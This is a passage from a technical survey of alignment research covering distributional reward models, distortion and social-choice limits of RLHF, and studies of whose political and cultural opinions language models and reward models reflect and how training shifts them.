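Their proposed repair, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the loss for a pair in which *a* beat *b* is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide spread marks a response about which judgements conflict for reasons the input does not reveal.

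Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Combining the two sets without labels hides which criterion each annotator used, so the criterion becomes hidden context. They then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is how often the harmful response scored higher than the safe one. The distributional rows use the version with fixed scores.

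| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's range of scores. Using it roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard model but lowered accuracy by two points. The improvement comes from the caution, since the mean score did worse than the standard model. The method also detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. The text explained 63% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 53% for harmlessness alone, but 41% for the two combined. These figures describe reward models, which Siththaranjan and colleagues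 did not use to train an assistant.

Caution suits jailbreaks because the safe response is usually right when the two criteria conflict, but it is a poor general rule for settling disputes between people. In the Pell Grant example, the bottom of the range for mentioning the grant is a loss of 1 point, so cautious scoring would still lead the model to leave it out. A developer who learns the spread knows that people disagree but must still decide whose preference should count.

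### How much average utility can pooling lose?

The Pell Grant example assumed that people always choose what they prefer. If each person's choices instead follow their own Bradley-Terry model, the strength of their preferences also affects the data. A high-income user with a 1-point preference would choose the version without the grant only 73% of the time, and that version's overall win rate would fall from 80% to 58%. If the preference were 0.4 points, the version with the grant would win overall.

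Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this kind of noise to bound how badly a method can do. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the trained policy always matches the best allowed one. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers *a* to *b* with probability σ(*k*(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))), where a larger *k* makes people more likely to choose the option they value more. (The paper writes this parameter as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) They analyse one prompt at a time and let the number of comparisons grow without limit.

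Their central quantity is

$$D = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

If people prefer the worst possible response to the best one 1% of the time, *k* is about 4.6 and *D* is 2.34. When each person supplies a single comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below *D*.

The proof uses a population in which the best response can't be identified from preference data. Suppose *k* is 4.6 and 2.3% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from the special response and 0.01 from every other. The few users with strong preferences exactly balance the many with weak ones, so preferences between any two responses split 50-50. Yet the special response has 2.34 times the average utility of the others.

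Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). NLHF searches for a policy that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against every other allowed policy, and it does this without fitting a reward. In their setting, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

| Method | Free to move any distance from the reference | Limited distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
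| RLHF and DPO | More than *D*, at most *D*<sup>2</sup> | Can grow exponentially with *k* |
| NLHF | *D* | *D* |

At *k* = 4.6, *D*<sup>2</sup> is about 5.5. The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy hardly ever produces. Suppose 96% of users get a utility of 1 from response C, 0.22 from A and 0 from B, while the other 4% want only B. Suppose also that nearly every comparison includes C. Against C, B wins 4.9% of the time and A wins 4.6%, so B gets a slightly higher reward than A.

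If the reference policy almost never writes C, training mainly moves probability between A and B. If the penalty is weak enough, nearly all of that probability moves to B, even though B's average utility is 0.04 and A's is 0.21. In a similar example with *k* = 10, A's average utility is more than 600 times B's. The loss can be even larger if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

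This construction depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy generates, which can occur with off-policy datasets. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, as they roughly do in the InstructGPT recipe.

### Overruling a unanimous choice

Average utility is only one standard for pooling. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two requirements from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, *a* gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some achievable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards produce that ranking.

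They assume that each response is a fixed list of features, that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, and that each annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum using their own weights. Under these conditions, any method that minimises a standard convex loss, including Bradley-Terry, can violate both requirements. The reward can put *b* above *a* when every annotator prefers *a*, even if each has supplied a full ranking.

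The unanimity failure comes from a reward model too simple to fit every comparison. Disagreement alone does not cause it, because the Borda count respects unanimous preferences when rewards are unrestricted. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) traces the failure to a limit on the model's weights. If annotators disagree about some pairs, large reward differences on those pairs increase the loss, which limits how large the weights can be. The fit then puts the available weight on the comparisons that affect the loss most.

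Their simplest example has one annotator and an explicit limit on the weights. The annotator gives detail a weight of 0.1 and accuracy a weight of 1. For detail and accuracy respectively, response A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 0) and C scores (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator ranks them A, C, B, because C's small gain in accuracy outweighs its small loss of detail. But the two comparisons that include A dominate the loss, because A differs from the other responses by at least one point of detail. The best fit therefore puts nearly all its weight on detail and ranks C below B, contrary to the annotator's ranking.

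Ge and colleagues show that counting only the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, which requires that a unanimous preference never be reversed. They construct a rule that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response that wins the most majority votes among those a weighted sum could put there. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof of the negative result but report that it can be corrected.

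A real reward model is a large neural network whose features also change during training, so it can fit far more than a weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. However, they construct each counterexample for a reward model whose size is already fixed. For weighted sums, they recover Pareto optimality when the differences between the compared options are spread evenly across all directions and are equal in size. Majorities can still lose in that setting, but the result suggests that developers could prevent some failures through their choice of pairs to compare.

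Unanimity is also rare when there are many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy note that requiring the reward to respect unanimous preferences matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. If those principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another should never get the higher reward.

### How large are the losses in practice?

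The Borda result holds for every population that meets its assumptions. The distortion bounds and axiom violations are worst cases, based on populations that researchers chose to produce failure. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and there are few direct measurements.

Using people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*) trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. With NLHF, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, meaning that the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A policy that could vary with group membership reduced the figure to 1.08. Part of the distortion under NLHF therefore comes from serving everyone the same mixture, which no pooling rule can avoid.

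Nasipuri and colleagues tested for axiom violations on real judgements from a dataset about deliberation. Their method directly penalises a weighted-sum reward for misranking pairs on which people agree unanimously or by majority. It produced 16% fewer violations than fitting the same form of reward with Bradley-Terry. This shows that Bradley-Terry makes avoidable errors on real data, but a relative reduction does not show how common or serious those errors are.

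Choosing among four coffees is very different from choosing among an assistant's answers, and most developers don't use NLHF. Researchers could get a closer estimate by turning the scores in PRISM into comparisons, training on those, and measuring how much of the average score the result loses, although people use the scale differently.

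## Whose opinions do the trained models express?

Researchers can give an opinion poll to a language model and compare its answers with those of people who took the same poll. The model's answers reflect everything that went into it, from its pretraining text to its annotators' judgements. The comparison can therefore show which groups a model resembles, but not why.

### Turning poll answers into a score

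*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. The questions cover subjects from guns to personal relationships, and the dataset includes answers from 60 demographic groups.

The researchers give the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. They leave out the option to refuse and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. They then compare this distribution with the share of a group's members who chose each option.

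Most options have an order, such as from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "Not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance *W*, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all of it by one option costs 1. The similarity of two distributions, averaged over a set of questions *Q*, is

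$$A(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where *N<sub>q</sub>* is the number of options. A score of 1 means that the distributions match exactly.

High scores are easier to get than they seem. Suppose 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of a group choose the four options of a question. A model with a fixed opinion, which always gives the first option, scores 0.75, and so does a model with no opinion, which gives every option a 25% chance.

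This matters for base models, whose answers may barely depend on the question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55% over 1,222 questions. The standard deviation was 9 points, compared with 41 for the instruction-tuned version. The base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" to every question.

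### The shift after feedback training

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were closest to those of Protestants, Catholics, moderates and people with low incomes. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The table compares the OpenAI base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning.

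| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The feedback-trained model is further from all of these groups, including liberals, than its starting model was. But its scores dropped least for liberals and people with high incomes, so they replaced moderates and people with low incomes as its closest matches.

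Part of the general drop comes from the model's answers becoming less varied. The model typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers were close to the most common ones among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Preference collapse would produce this pattern, but polling a finished model is not enough to confirm that it was the cause.

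The models' political lean also varied by subject and developer. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled a base model, with scores of 0.778 for very conservative people, 0.804 for moderates and 0.782 for very liberal people.

### Comparing countries

OpinionQA covers only Americans. For a wider comparison, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

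$$\mathrm{JS}(P, R) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + R)$$

Here *P* and *R* are the answer distributions of the model and the country. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure does not depend on the order of the options.

One Anthropic assistant gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but its answers could still differ sharply from those of any country. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

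Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from Russia would answer did bring its answers closer to Russians' answers overall, but sometimes the model relied on a stereotype. For example, about 31% of both Russians and Americans call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 74% when asked how a Russian would answer.

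### Dialects, languages and countries, stage by stage

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares four chat models with their base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to find out what happens during training. For three of the four, it also examines the version after SFT and before preference training.

Their dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain other words. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word from the conversation. The Llama base model guessed correctly only about 5% of the time and the Mistral base model about 8%, with little difference between dialects. SFT improved accuracy for all three dialects, but by different amounts. The table shows the gains in percentage points for two models trained from Mistral.

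| Model after SFT | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Training on demonstrations widened the gap between dialects from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. The preference training that followed changed much less. It significantly improved performance on American English in the Zephyr model and had no significant effect in Starling. Most of the disparity therefore came from the demonstrations.

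SFT data also explained much of the difference between languages. Tülu 2's SFT data was meant to be in English, but about 13% of the examples were in other languages, and the model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English, and its accuracy at finding answers in a passage fell significantly in six of the nine. All four chat models got worse at this task in Bengali. Tülu's SFT data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million.

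To compare opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more similar Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people elsewhere.

| Compared with | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models followed similar trends. Every base model resembled Nigerians more than Americans, while every chat model resembled Americans more than Nigerians. The models' similarity to Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to their similarity to Americans. The shifts were modest, at 2 to 6 points, but all were in the same direction.

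### The opinions of reward models

Reward models write no answers, but they do score them. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models each OpinionQA question with each possible answer and turned the scores into an opinion distribution:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

The sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

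The groups that ranked best included people from the American South, people with less formal education, people with incomes below $30,000 and those who identified with a party other than the main two. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked worst. The ranking was fairly consistent across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and almost zero for citizenship (0.05). Prompts that told the reward model to answer as a member of a group had little effect.

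Yang's reward models look more like Santurkar and colleagues' base models than like text-davinci-003. The groups they match most closely are not the wealthy and educated ones that text-davinci-003 resembled.

Converting rewards into probabilities may explain some of this. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of about 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, while rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. The order of preference is the same, but the second set of probabilities resembles a population with mixed views. This could be one reason similarity to all PRISM participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. It could also affect which groups rank as most similar, since a group whose members disagree a lot is close to any nearly even distribution.

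Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit about countries, such as which has the best flag, and used reward models to score full-sentence answers naming each of 181 countries. They avoided multiple choice because they considered reward models poorly suited to such short answers. The rankings from Starling's reward model correlated at 0.93 with Americans' views of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, and at 0.85 with those in a 2023 poll.

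The chat model that Starling's developers trained with this reward model did not adopt its ranking of countries, but ranked them much as other Mistral-based models did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions probably did not come up in preference training, so the reward model could not change the answers. A reward model can therefore have a strong bias that the chat model trained with it does not learn.

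### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The political lean appears in at least one newer OpenAI model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, released in 2025, on OpinionQA and found its opinions more similar to those of Democrats (0.709) than to those of Republicans (0.662).

The evidence for the loss of variety is stronger. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent base models with their post-trained versions on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. The models answered as interviewees in their own words, without seeing the answer options, and another language model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. Some prompts assigned the interviewee to a group, such as Republicans or Protestants. The table shows the average distances between the models' answers and human answers, converted to OpinionQA's scale.

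| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Choosing among the options at random would score 0.81. The base models did better than random, so their advantage here can't be just a lack of opinions. The post-trained models did as badly as chance or worse, even with settings that encouraged varied output. They also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

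The Western lean also recurs, including in models from China. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used ten survey questions to place models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map arranges countries by two dimensions of values, one of which runs from survival (security and getting by) to self-expression. All ten models they could place, including the Chinese models Qwen2.5 and Yi, fell in the self-expression half. Two others refused too many questions to be placed.

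*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) similarly found that GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models matched American survey answers closely and Chinese ones poorly, even when prompted in Chinese. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could match either country's answers with suitable prompts, so the lean toward American answers is easier to change in some models than in others.

Models can differ from the public in the advice they give as well as in their answers to polls. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 responses by GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini to personal dilemmas set in ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than people's answers to the World Values Survey, with the largest gap in Nigeria. In Japan, it was less individualist.

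Post-training can shift the same value in opposite directions in different models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that post-training made Llama and Qwen more willing to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, and made DeepSeek and Mistral less willing.

### How reliable are the surveys?

A model's answer can depend on the format of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions in several versions. Reversing the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is the standard deviation across the 15 countries in their comparison.

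The answer options offered to a model also affect the result. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when GPT-4o had to favour one side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. The forced choice therefore shows which way the model leans, but not whether it would take a side if it didn't have to.

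Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability with a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{seed}} + \sigma_{\mathrm{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the variation between repeated runs plus the variation between wordings of the prompt, and its denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o. Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from one another.

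This is strong evidence against reading much into one model's exact position. It is less informative about a lean that all the models share, because the denominator measures only differences between models. If every model gave the same Western answer, the denominator would be zero and the ratio infinite.

Averaging over many questions also removes some noise. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and option orders and got the same overall results. But averaging cannot remove an error that is the same on every question, such as a model's tendency to choose the first option when the options always run from agreement to disagreement.

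The scoring rule can also change the result. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) shows that comparing only majority answers can make groups look further apart than comparing their full distributions of answers does, and that switching between the two scores can change how the training methods rank.

Multiple-choice questions may also fail to show how an assistant behaves in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1 to 2% in feedback-trained models, although developers encourage such models to avoid taking sides. Durmus and colleagues' model chose "Depends on the situation" for the question about unmarried adults, then added that as an AI system it had no personal beliefs. When researchers offer a neutral answer, models choose it more often after training. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers on political questions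 rose after instruction tuning from 3% to 22% for Gemma, from 0% to 11% for Llama and from 5% to 16% for Qwen.

Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such surveys "fundamentally invalid". The loss of variety is the best supported finding, since it appears in both answer probabilities and free text. The Western lean is also fairly well supported as an average across models, with exceptions. The liberal lean is clear in the OpenAI models tested but less certain as a general effect of feedback training. Rankings of similar models and claims based on a single question need repeated tests with different wordings.

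### Why resemblance does not show cause

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's trained models resembled the annotators described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and educated. They warned against concluding that the annotators caused the match, because OpenAI has not published the data or described the annotators behind its commercial models. The match is also looser than it seems, because nearly half of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while OpinionQA compares models only with people in the United States.

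Few of InstructGPT's annotators were over 65, and the trained models represented that age group poorly. But the base models, which were trained without annotators, also represented it poorly, so the shortage of older annotators may not explain the result.

GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements for three of Ryan and colleagues' four chat models, yet all four moved towards American opinion. Human annotators may have influenced GPT-4 earlier, but no panel of Americans chose between those three models' responses. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. If the annotators' opinions were the main cause, more training on their judgements should have had some effect.

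Several other causes could produce the same resemblance. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the pretraining and post-training datasets it examined leaned the same way on policy issues, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that its base model was not neutral on Pew's questions. Annotation guidelines can have the same effect. If a developer tells annotators to reward answers that follow the scientific consensus on climate change, the model will resemble whichever groups accept that consensus, even if the annotators do not. To separate these causes, researchers have to train models that differ in only one of them.

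## Do a model's values come from its starting point or from the preference data?

In the exact solution derived earlier, the odds between two responses *a* and *b* depend on both inputs, and taking logarithms separates them:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right comes from the starting model and the second from the annotators' judgements. Suppose a model is nine times as likely to support a policy as to oppose it, but 60% of annotators prefer the opposing response. With β at 0.1, the trained model would oppose the policy 87% of the time. In theory, a modest majority of annotators can easily overturn the opinions a model starts with, but training on real preference data seldom has so large an effect.

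### SFT sets the first stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions throughout training, not only at the end. They drew 550 questions from the prompts in PRISM, covering 11 contested topics such as abortion and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

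They began with SFT on base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. Both are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the opinions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama model expressed about immigration. SFT on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

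These differences match the stances in the training data. Among WildChat examples on similar subjects, 72% were neutral, and in a sample of those, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. In Alpaca, 67% of the examples were supportive. The Llama model therefore seems to have learned from WildChat to avoid such questions, as GPT-3.5 does, and from Alpaca to agree. A developer who chooses between two general-purpose SFT datasets is also choosing which opinions the model will express when preference training begins.

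### Why common preference data change so little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons. They used PPO, DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

Bhatia and colleagues concluded that preference training changed stances little or not at all. Their figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points, but support for climate action rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, both more than the 15-point rise in support for immigration after SFT on Alpaca. The neutral share also fell for every method on all three topics in the UltraFeedback table. Graders who reward helpfulness may mark down refusals, which would push a model towards taking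 sides, but Bhatia and colleagues did not test this.

Still, most of the changes were modest, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses express much the same values. For each pair, they measured

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \big(p_s(y_w) - p_s(y_l)\big)^2}$$

where *p<sub>s</sub>* is the probability that a response takes stance *s* (support, neutral or oppose). The gap is 0 if both responses take the same stance, and about 1.41 if one clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Obi and colleagues' audit of Anthropic's data likewise found almost the same values on both sides.

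A pair of responses that take the same stance cannot teach the reward model which stance to prefer. If a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage and both responses favour it, the annotator may choose the one with the clearer explanation. The reward model can learn from this to favour clarity, but it learns nothing about the minimum wage. The second term in the formula is then close to zero for the choice between supporting and opposing an increase, so the starting policy determines which stance the model takes.

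However, the measure is unsigned, so it cannot show which stance annotators preferred in the few pairs that did differ. If they mostly preferred the same stance, even those few pairs could have contributed to the larger shifts.

### When the two responses take opposite sides

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data and had Qwen2.5 72B write two responses to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They made one version of the dataset in which the supporting response was always the chosen one, and another with the labels swapped.

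The table shows how many percentage points the chosen stance rose when the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained further after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Support | 5 | 44 | 24 |
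| Climate action | Oppose | 4 | 57 | 2 |

When the two responses in each preference pair disagreed, DPO changed the model's stances dramatically, while PPO barely changed them. Since DPO could move the same kind of model this far, the shifts after ordinary DPO were small largely because of the data.

Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO moves a model only partway when the chosen stance conflicts with what SFT taught. Their full results fit this claim for Qwen but not for Llama. Across all 11 topics, DPO raised opposition in the Qwen model by an average of 23 points and support by 44. In the Llama model, it raised opposition by an average of 49 points and support by 42, and it raised opposition to abortion by 90.

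The finding about PPO also depends on the SFT data. In the models that had received SFT on WildChat, PPO seldom moved the chosen stance by more than a few points. But the results for models trained on Alpaca show PPO raising opposition by an average of 36 points, compared with 27 for DPO. (The published shifts for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen are identical throughout, so one set is probably a copying error.)

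Coverage could explain the difference, because PPO can reinforce only the stances that a model already writes. DPO lowered the share of the Alpaca model's answers that opposed climate action by 14 points, so that share must have been at least 14% before preference training. When the WildChat version of Llama trained on supportive responses, no method lowered opposition by more than 8 points on any topic, which suggests that the model wrote few opposing answers to begin with.

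Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They found that a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, so the penalty probably plays some part. But their penalty coefficient was 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, which should have given PPO more freedom. DPO also had 20 times the learning rate of PPO and SimPO. The experiment shows what each method did at fairly typical settings, but it can't show that one method is inherently better at changing values.

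They also appear to have the effect of β in DPO backwards. They write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to its reference, but it normally lets the model move further from it. However, a smaller β does shrink DPO's first updates, so a short run could produce the pattern they describe.

### Undoing a preference

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* varies the starting point and the data together. The researchers took poll questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and wrote 25 rewordings of each training question. They then built eleven training sets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100%. SFT on these sets turned Llama 3.1 8B into eleven starting models. Among each model's answers that matched either party, the share matching Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% across the models.

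They trained each of these models again on each of the eleven mixtures. A second round of SFT could balance any of them, always with a mixture of 40% to 60% Democratic answers. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. When the training included GRPO, some models could not reach balance with any mixture.

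The objectives predict much of this. SFT aims to reproduce the distribution of answers in its data, and the starting model does not appear in that target. DPO aims for the reference policy adjusted by the rewards. If the labels on a question split evenly, the two answers have equal rewards, so the target is simply the reference. To bring a model that prefers one answer by odds of *o* to 1 back to an even split, the share of labels favouring the other answer has to be

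$$\sigma(\beta \log o)$$

Suppose the starting model favors one of two answers by 99 to 1, and the penalty for moving away from that model (β) is 0.1. Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, labelers must prefer the other answer 61% of the time for the trained model to give each answer equally often. GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers to the same prompt, so it also can't learn from a partisan model that gives the same answer in every sample.

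After every training sequence, the models also exaggerated the majority view in their training data on the questions the data covered. For instance, a model trained with 70% Democratic answers sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, so the results test the mathematics more cleanly than they test how an assistant talks about politics.

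### Values inside the reward model

So far, the starting point has meant the model the policy is trained from, but the reward model also starts as a language model and can be another source of values.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored possible one-word answers. They focused on two groups of words that psychologists use to study values: agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

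The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Half of the questions asked for the worst thing instead of the best, and on those the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that merely favoured certain words would score them highly on both kinds of question. That may have happened with authority words, which the Llama models ranked higher than the Gemma models did as both the best and the worst thing.

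Christian and colleagues found the same difference between Llama and Gemma before any reward training, in the probabilities that the language models gave to these words. It was present in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. To search all the words the two models share, they gave each one a score:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p + q)\,\log \frac{q}{p}$$

where *p* is its probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. The logarithm alone would be the reward that turns Gemma into Llama, by the relation that DPO also uses, but it produces large values for words that neither model would ever write. A word with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9. Multiplying by the average probability reduces this to almost nothing, while a word at 5% under Gemma and 50% under Llama still scores 0.63.

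Among answers for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" most favoured Llama's 3-billion-parameter model over Gemma's smallest one, and "Love" ranked last apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

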